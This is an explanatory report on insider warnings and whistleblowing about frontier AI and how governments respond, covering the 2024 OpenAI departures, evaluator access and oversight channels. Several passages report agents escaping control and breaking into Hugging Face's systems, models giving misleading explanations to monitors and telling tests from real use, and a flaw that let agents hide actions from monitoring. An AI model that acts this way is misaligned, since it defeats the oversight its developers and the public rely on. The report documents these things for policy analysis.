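# Insider warnings and whistleblowing as triggers for government action on frontier AI

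## What is an insider warning, and what can it lead a government to do?

An insider warning is a statement that a company's work is dangerous, made by someone with direct knowledge of that work. The insider may be a current or former employee, a contractor or a board member, and may speak in public or in private. People at companies that make cigarettes, reactors and aircraft have given such warnings. Employees of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have done so more recently, and some of them want new training to stop. Government responses have ranged from silence to new laws, and they depend on the channel a warning goes through as well as on whether it is right.

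Whistleblowing is a narrower term than insider warning. Under the standard definition, from Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985), it occurs when current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act. This definition fits AI awkwardly because training a model that might one day escape human control may break no law, so an insider can know of a danger without having any wrongdoing to disclose. For AI, whistleblowing has to include disclosing danger to someone who could do something about it.

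### Frontier training and the companies that do it

Frontier training is the computing that produces the most capable AI models of the day. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts as the model works through examples. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it further on selected data and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards the outputs they want and penalises the others. They alternate these techniques with tests until the model meets their specifications. Building a leading system from scratch costs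 hundreds of millions of dollars.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of mid-2026, the largest training run it knew of was for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Few companies can work at this level. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the later name of xAI). Its median estimates for December 2025 range from the equivalent of about 615,000 Nvidia H100 chips for SpaceXAI to 1.74 million for OpenAI. The estimates are uncertain, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Only some of this capacity goes to training models. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to serve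 customers, and most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Safety staff at these companies try to find problems with a model before outsiders do. They work out how a person might misuse it or how it might fail (threat modelling), test it for dangerous abilities such as helping with weapons or hacking (capability evaluations), record incidents, and build filters and monitoring. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents describing how they plan to manage such risks. Most of this work remains voluntary.

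Companies test models throughout development, so employees see results long before the public sees a product, and some models never become products. An unreleased model is one that a company has trained, and may use for its own work, without offering it to anyone else. Such a model can still be dangerous. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson acknowledged in November 2026 that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

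### Five forms of warning

A **public resignation**, in which the insider leaves and explains why, is the most visible form of insider warning. The researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and explained why in posts on X that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

An **open letter** lets many people sign the same statement, so that no signatory speaks out alone. In 2024, current and former employees of frontier AI companies signed one that argued for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblower protection.

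A **leaked document** is an internal record that an insider passes to someone outside. Chelsea Manning, a US Army analyst, anonymously sent military records to the website WikiLeaks, a case included in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). An insider who instead talks anonymously to a reporter gives readers less to check. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, relied on more than two dozen sources, and its account is only as good as their judgement and the reporter's.

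**Testimony** is given before lawmakers or a court, who can question the witness. In October 2026, Coxon told the New York City Council that developers do not know how to keep AI systems from forming their own goals (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, 2026).

The last type is the **confidential report**, which the public may never hear about. It can go to a regulator such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets and received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year. It can also stay inside the company. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits Microsoft for letting employees report concerns about its frontier AI safety framework anonymously and promising them protection from retaliation.

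Warnings that take the same form can come with different evidence. A person who testifies may bring test results and memos, or only an opinion. Documentary evidence consists of internal records that others can check without trusting the person who supplies them. An expressed concern is a judgement or fear that an insider offers without such records. Most of what AI employees have said in public is of this kind.

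### The response levels

Government responses to insider warnings differ widely in kind, so this report uses a scale from 0 to 6 to compare cases.

| Level | Response | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | In 2001 the SEC let drop a warning from the analyst Harry Markopolos about Bernard Madoff's investment fund, a vast fraud |
| 1 | Statements, letters and hearings | In 2018 US senators questioned Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's handling of personal data |
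| 2 | Formal investigation | In 2016 German authorities investigated a pharmacist who was giving cancer patients too little of their medicine |
| 3 | Duties to disclose or to protect whistleblowers | The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who reveal corporate fraud |
| 4 | Binding safety rules | Since 1968 US rules have required seat belts in new cars |
| 5 | Restriction of a particular product | Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China |
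| 6 | Halt of the activity | In 2023 Germany shut its last nuclear power stations |

The levels are ordered by how tightly each response binds the company. A level 3 law changes who may speak and what a company must reveal, but the company can carry on with its work as before. Congress finds such laws fairly easy to pass. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower protections in more than fifty federal statutes besides the one that covers government employees. Level 4 responses affect the work itself. An order that kept one frontier model off the market would be level 5, and a ban on frontier training would be level 6. A higher level is not necessarily better policy, since a thorough investigation can do more for safety than a badly drafted rule.

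The scale rates a government by what it has done, not by what its members propose. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. His announcement is a statement (level 1), but the bill would be level 6 if Congress passed it and the president signed it. The scale also excludes decisions that companies make on their own. For example, OpenAI told Axios in November 2026 that it had adopted, without government involvement, safety requirements that could slow its releases.

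### Four steps from knowledge to action

A warning can lead to any of these responses only if an insider learns something, tells someone, is believed, and reaches an official with the power and the will to act. *Whistles as Loud as their Recipients?* (Rathke, 2018), an undergraduate study, reconstructs a case in which a warning got through. An employee on the commercial side of a pharmacy in the German city of Bottrop discovered that the owner was secretly underdosing cancer drugs. The employee took detailed expense reports and an unopened infusion bag to a lawyer, who filed a complaint with the public prosecutor. The authorities took five months to respond, but they ended the practice.

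Many warnings are never given because the insider does not see the danger. This is a particular worry with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. According to IBTimes UK's summary, Axios's sources described unreleased models that produced misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. An insider can also see a danger that does not exist.

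Insiders who see a problem often keep quiet. Among the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, at least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 40% had to overcome doubt that anyone would act. The fear was reasonable, since employers or others retaliated in 57–67% of cases. The sample includes only people who spoke up and got a result, so it probably understates how strongly these concerns deter other insiders. People who work in frontier AI face added pressure to stay quiet because their jobs pay extremely well and the field is so small that they may lose friends as well as a career if they speak up.

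The next obstacle is being believed, and the first person to hear a concern is usually a manager. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) examines an advice line's notes on 868 people in the United Kingdom who had raised a concern at work. Of these, 484 raised it at least twice, 142 at least three times, and 22 four times. Even at the third attempt, about 60% went to someone inside the organisation. In 72% of cases the suspected wrongdoer outranked the person complaining. The notes overrepresent failures, since an employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to call an advice line, but they show how long a concern can circulate inside an organisation before an outsider hears it.

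In Rathke's second case, tax investigators in Frankfurt reported that someone was obstructing their work, but the head of the tax office, who received the report, was the person responsible. Superiors up to the state finance ministry then retaliated against them. The complaint had an effect only after prosecutors, politicians and journalists took it up, and the authorities then dissolved the office.

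A sound warning can also be overlooked when it goes to an outside recipient. Critics of the SEC's whistleblower programme point out that 30 to 50 people have to sift its tens of thousands of tips a year. The agency gave awards to 47 whistleblowers in 2024. That number understates how many tips were useful, because only tips that lead to large penalties earn awards.

The last step requires a recipient with both the power and the will to act. In later work summarised by Vandekerckhove and Phillips, Near and Miceli proposed that whistleblowing succeeds more often when the recipient is powerful, but only if that recipient also supports the whistleblower. Recipients commonly have the will but not the power. A city council can hold a hearing on AI, but it has no authority over a laboratory in another state. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said after the Axios article that Americans deserved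 to hear directly from the employees, but one member of Congress cannot compel a company to produce them. The reverse also occurs. An administration that is keen to win a race with China may have the legal means to restrict training but not want to use them.

### Did the warning cause the response?

Even if a warning passes all four steps, or seems to, and the government then acts, the warning may have played no part in the action. A trigger is an event without which the government would not have acted when it did, so a warning is not a trigger if the government would have acted at that time anyway.

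The Bottrop pharmacy case clearly meets this test, because without the employee's complaint the investigation would have come later or not at all. Patients could not tell how much of a drug their infusions contained, and nothing in Rathke's account suggests that prosecutors suspected the owner before the complaint.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is harder to attribute to an insider warning. Sherron Watkins, a vice-president of the energy company Enron, warned its chairman in an August 2001 memo that accounting scandals could bring the company down. Enron went bankrupt in December, and Congress passed the Act the following July. But Congress learned of the memo only after the bankruptcy, when demands for reform were already loud, and the law would very probably have passed without it. Internal auditors at the telecommunications firm WorldCom have a better claim to have influenced the law, although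 Enron's collapse had already built support for reform. They uncovered a fraud worth billions of dollars, which the company announced in June 2002, weeks before the Senate voted on the bill.

A trigger therefore need not be the only cause. Near and Miceli likewise judged whistleblowing effective when a wrong ends "at least partly because of whistleblowing" and within a reasonable time, though the trigger test is stricter about timing. Nobody can rerun events without the warning, so whether it was a trigger has to be judged from indirect evidence, such as whether an investigation was already open, whether a bill already existed, and whether governments that heard no warning acted at about the same time. An official's own explanation is weaker evidence, because politicians like to cite alarmed experts in support of what they already wanted. Sanders had called for AI safeguards before Coxon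 resigned, so the resignation may have determined the day he announced his bill without changing his mind.

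## What do AI company employees know that governments do not?

An insider warning can trigger government action only if it gives officials information they lack or a reason to take seriously what they already know. Employees of frontier AI companies have information that governments lack, because they work with a new model for weeks or months before its release. Governments see only part of what employees see, usually shortly before release and usually because the company has agreed to show them. A warning is more useful when insiders know much more than officials do, provided that the insiders judge well what they see.

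### The gap between internal and public models

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Companies have continued to hold back stronger models. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and said it would not release a model that capable at mathematics for many months. By late 2026, unreleased models were doing original mathematics. Mills reported that an Anthropic mathematician had used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and that OpenAI had used another to help produce hundreds of proofs.

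Companies like to announce results of this kind, so governments hear about them quickly, but governments can be slower to learn of failures. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed the attack that month, but later reports from OpenAI and outside researchers showed that it was larger and more severe than the company first reported, and that agents had escaped its control on other occasions, according to WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). The outside researchers say OpenAI knew about some of these incidents and kept quiet. If they are right, some employees knew of escapes that officials had no way to ask about.

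A few outsiders do see internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This access included the models' raw chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The companies took part voluntarily, and the assessment covered one month.

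### What governments can see

METR has argued since January 2025 that testing a model just before release is not enough, because before then thieves may steal it, or it may cause damage while the company's own staff are using it. But most channels open to governments depend on release.

| Channel | What officials learn | Does it cover a model that only the company uses? |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Results of its own tests, mostly before release | Only if the company offers the model |
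| US testing centre and the June 2026 executive order | Results of a review of up to 30 days before a planned release | Not unless the company volunteers it |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of companies' own risk assessments, and reports of critical incidents | Yes, but officials get the company's summary |
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed a computing threshold, then safety information once it is on the market | Partly, and lawyers dispute how far |
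| Company publications | Test results and risk reports | When the company chooses |

The US Commerce Department's testing centre was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new name refers to "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI. The centre has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

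The June order let developers submit their most capable models for review before a planned release to trusted partners (Jenner & Block, *New AI Executive Order*). Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) quotes the clause that rules out any mandatory licence or preclearance. Officials use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that developers and members of Congress need some public test of which models are covered. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the range of models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not tell.

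The British institute is better funded but has no more legal power. Since 2024, it has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release under voluntary agreements. No British law requires a company to hand over a model it does not plan to sell.

California's law goes furthest on internal use. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developers set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests and protects some whistleblowers. It also requires developers to report incidents, but a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, so a break-in at another company's servers might not qualify on that ground.

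Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission when a model passes, or will pass, 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. Developers may have to do this while the model is still being trained, but the notice does not cover what the model can do. The heavier duties, such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, apply to models on the European market.

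Companies publish a good deal that the law does not require. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, cover misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) and the automation of its own research, but they leave things out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, when reviewing one report, METR read a version with five passages missing from the public one, saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Critics also doubt how firmly such documents bind a company. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance has no binding provisions on internal use.

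### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside safety assessor with employee-like access to a company. The nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tried a version of this at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in late October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive material, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that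 affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

In September, after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would follow. The two companies then settled on different terms. Anthropic's aim, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a company's systems and what the company understands. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public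 without revealing the redacted content. METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the internal design of a model).

The last exclusion could matter a great deal. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information, which they dispute. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had argued inside the company that new architectures could make models harder to understand or control. An evaluator who cannot see the architecture may notice that a model writes down less of its reasoning, but will struggle to tell whether the design is the cause and whether the next model will be worse.

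OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The agreements let them see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that this falls well short of the access Altman promised, because the projects are brief, the assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower job than it had proposed. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it may say when OpenAI declines to confirm it. Transluce cannot tell the public its results on models that exist only inside the company, which are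 the models governments see least.

These arrangements serve the public and the companies first, and officials will mostly learn what the evaluators publish. The White House Accord of September 2026, a one-page voluntary agreement with six companies, provides for audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. But the companies choose who examines them. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this tie with an open letter in which evaluators argued for avoiding such relationships.

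### Are insiders good early warners?

Employees have better access than any of these outsiders, but no employee sees everything. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, staff could discuss the project only with colleagues the company had admitted to it. A safety team member may know one model's test results thoroughly but nothing about its successor's design.

Automation is a newer limit on what employees know. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Staff increasingly rely on tools that summarise or monitor this work, and the pilot at OpenAI showed that such tools can miss things.

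Staff may also have differed from the public in how worried they were about AI before they joined. People who fear AI are more likely to apply for safety jobs, so a safety researcher's alarm may predate anything they saw at work. An engineer who joined for other reasons and became alarmed would be more persuasive. Selection also works in the other direction, since staff who think the work is indefensible tend to leave, and those who stay often own shares in the company.

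Coxon's case shows how hard it is to tell private knowledge from opinion. He said his concerns came from seeing first-hand how fast the systems were improving. But the "holy s—" moment he described came from METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which was public and concerned a company he no longer worked for. He resigned days later. His colleagues recognised the argument at once, and one wrote that he had taken "the group chat public", The Irish Times reported. Officials could learn more from his resignation about how many staff were worried than about what any model had done.

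Press reports did not show governments what share of staff were worried, because reporters relied on people who agreed to talk. The article in The Irish Times drew on only a dozen employees. Mills's sources disagreed, with some thinking the control problem fixable and others wanting companies to stop training new models. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed the wider field, asking 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, but 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. Most of them did not work at frontier companies, and they answered three years before the incidents of 2026.

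### The record of insiders' forecasts

The best-known forecast involving a former insider is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and may then escape human control. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, published it in April 2025 with four co-authors, most of them from outside the AI companies. In February 2026 the team graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the team had expected AI agents to solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, but the best scores that August were about 75%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

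That is a respectable result, although the team graded its own predictions. At 65% of the pace, a development expected in two years takes about three, and a government that needs years to pass a law can tolerate an error of that size. But the grades cover only the scenario's opening, in which AI gets better at coding and companies earn more money. The events that would justify stopping a training run begin in 2027, and success at predicting benchmark scores is weak evidence about whether a system will turn on its makers. It is also unclear how much Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI helped his forecasting. He wrote an earlier forecast that many readers consider strikingly accurate, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, before he joined the company.

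Other insiders' forecasts have been right about the direction but wrong about the speed or the harm. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That autumn he said this had come true for many teams at Anthropic, but it had not across the software industry. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, having found no strong evidence of misuse.

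### What staff can observe and what they can only predict

Insiders are most reliable about events they have witnessed. They can report that a model cheated on a test, that managers shortened a safety evaluation, or that an agent reached a system it had no permission to enter. Each of these leaves logs, messages or transcripts that an investigator can ask for. Loss of control over a much stronger model has not happened, so even a company's most senior researcher can only predict it. Coxon's claim about the speed of improvement concerns what insiders have witnessed, while his claim that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is a prediction.

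The two overlap in statements about whether a company's safety methods still work. The misleading explanations that Mills's sources described are one example. Another, with better evidence, is the flaw that METR and Redwood Research found at OpenAI, which concerned whether anyone would see what an agent was doing. An employee who reported it would give officials a problem that an engineer could reproduce in an afternoon and that bears directly on whether a company would notice it was losing control.

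## What did the warnings of 2024 change?

Most of the insiders who warned about frontier AI in 2024 had worked at OpenAI. They thought the company was neglecting the dangers of its future models, and they objected to contracts that stopped former staff from saying so. OpenAI began undoing the contracts within a week after they became public. Governments moved far more slowly, and none limited how the company trained its models.

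### The departures from OpenAI

The conflict began in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman over doubts about his candour and reinstated him days later. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to remove him. Sutskever and Jan Leike led Superalignment, a team OpenAI had set up that year to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company had promised the team 20% of its computing power over four years.

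William Saunders, a research engineer, left OpenAI in February 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job was to forecast AI progress, followed in April. He told his team by email that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence. He told The New York Times that he had urged Altman the year before to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed.

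That April OpenAI also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in June that he had written a memo about the company's weak defences against espionage and had sent it to the board after a serious security incident. He said that human resources then gave him a formal warning, and that the company later told him the memo was the reason it was firing him instead of warning him again. He described the alleged leak as a planning document that he had shared with outside researchers after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI has said that his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

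Sutskever and Leike resigned in mid-May. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do most of the work that people do) safely. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He added that his team had been struggling to get computing power, according to Lawfare. OpenAI dissolved the team the same week. By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half the staff who had worked on long-term risks had left by late August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Miles Brundage, who had advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October and wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready.

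Officials could have checked few of these statements. Leike's complaint about computing power was an exception, because OpenAI had publicly promised the team computing power and its records would show how much the team received. No government agency is known to have asked for those records.

### The exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vested, or became theirs, as they worked. Departing employees received a release agreement with a non-disparagement clause, a promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity. The agreement also forbade signatories to reveal that it existed, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote in Vox on 17 May (quoted in Willison, 2024). Vox later reported that OpenAI had given some departing employees seven days to sign, although its own terms allowed sixty.

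Nobody who signed could expose the arrangement without breaking it. Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said he had wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI later, though he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining. He valued his equity at about $1.7 million. In reply to a forum post by simeon_c, who wanted to reward him for the sacrifice, he said it was at least 85% of his family's net worth.

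Altman apologised the day after Piper's story. In a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published leaked company documents. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, though a signature does not prove that he had noticed the clause. The dispute resurfaced in April 2025, when twelve former employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew. By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor.

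In a memo on 23 May, OpenAI promised its former employees that it would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It released them from the non-disparagement clause unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. NBC Los Angeles published the text of the memo. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

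Altman said the company had begun to correct its exit paperwork about a month earlier. But Vox had found the old terms in a document dated 29 April, and OpenAI released people from them only six days after the first story. Kokotajlo's refusal and Piper's reporting therefore seem to have triggered OpenAI's decision, but the response scale does not count decisions by companies. OpenAI also kept some leverage over former staff. Its shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so former staff depended on sales that the company organised, and Vox reported that it had threatened to shut some people out of them.

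### A right to warn

On 4 June 2024 thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person to sign by name while employed at a frontier company. The AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig advised the signatories without charge.

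The signatories asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and will not punish such criticism by withholding vested economic benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns about risk to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
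3. It will support open criticism, including in public, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the fourth principle, the signatories accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential material unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public.

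They said existing law did not help them because ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated. They added that their confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, answered that the company welcomed rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline for staff. The hotline fell well short of the second principle, which called for reports to reach regulators and outside experts as well.

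### How sceptics read the warnings

Some critics saw such warnings as advertising. The linguist Emily Bender, among others, had argued since 2023 that talk of extinction makes AI products seem more powerful than they are. That explanation fits the companies' own statements better than it fits the signatories, who were asking for constraints on their employers. Kokotajlo had also been prepared to lose most of his wealth. His refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said, but not that his forecasts were right.

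More evidence supported the charge of grievance. Several of the people who left had been on the losing side of the struggle over Altman, Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Aschenbrenner had been fired. Some of the former employees also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that critics accuse of promoting doomsday scenarios. The best counterexample is Nanda, who wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed because any company trying to build AGI had to show that it deserved the public's trust.

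The forecasts were speculative. Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50%, and the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. But the signatories pointed out that AI companies and governments had acknowledged such risks, and the four principles don't depend on a particular probability. Some of the allegations also concerned past events. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of Bing in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but after publication it reportedly conceded that they had involved an early version of GPT-4. An investigator with access to the board's records could have settled the matter.

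Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to the letter. He agreed that the field needed whistleblower protection, but thought the fourth principle would let safety staff publish confidential material on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings. That would be a serious problem, because excluded researchers would learn less that they could warn about. The conditions attached to the principle address part of the objection, but they do not settle who decides whether a company's internal process is adequate.

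### Washington's response

In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers revealed that they had filed a complaint with the SEC alleging that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. This gave them a legal argument that the safety concerns lacked, because an SEC rule bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. The SEC has announced no action against OpenAI over the complaint, but it may have opened an investigation, since it usually keeps them confidential.

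Members of Congress took up the complaint quickly. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator who had campaigned against restrictive non-disclosure agreements for more than a decade, wrote to Altman on 1 August. He asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms, how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities, and how many SEC investigations the company had faced. He also cited a Washington Post report in which employees said OpenAI had "squeezed" safety testing of its GPT-4o model to meet a launch date in May. Grassley was then in the Senate minority and could not force the company to answer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Democrats, also wrote to Altman, citing the New York Times story about the June warning.

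On 17 September, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on insiders' views of AI. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, including Saunders and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to dismiss Altman. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024) focused on topics that people inside the leading companies discussed very differently from people outside.

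*Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) contains the most specific claims. Saunders said that for long periods OpenAI had security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He said the company had repeatedly put releases ahead of rigorous testing. He added that o1, which OpenAI had announced a few days earlier, could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, and warned that without rigorous testing, developers might miss such abilities.

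Saunders had seen the security weaknesses, and logs or former colleagues could have confirmed them. His estimate that AGI might arrive in as little as three years was a prediction. He supplied no internal records with either claim, although he attached the June letter to his testimony. He asked the senators for a clear point of contact for insiders, legal protection for whistleblowers, outside testing before and after release, and an independent oversight body. The chair, Richard Blumenthal, and the senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had already proposed such a body in 2023. They would probably have held further AI hearings anyway, but the subject of this one came from the year's warnings.

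### California's SB 1047

Insiders came closer to influencing a binding safety law in California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, before the resignations became news, so the warnings did not prompt it. The bill would have protected whistleblowers and required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and be able to shut a model down.

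OpenAI opposed the bill in August. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied in an open letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation and was now resisting it. On 9 September more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon pose severe risks, such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was feasible for companies to test for such risks.

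Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones used in risky settings might be just as dangerous. The employees could speak with authority about how dangerous a large model might be and whether a company could test it, but their letter did not address Newsom's stated objection about which models to regulate. He had also heard from opponents in the industry and in Congress.

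### Which laws came from the warnings?

The table rates what governments did after the warnings.

| Government response | Level | Link to the warnings of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No public SEC action on the complaint | 0 | Insiders made the complaint |
| Letters to Altman from members of Congress, August 2024 | 1 | Direct: the letters cite the insiders |
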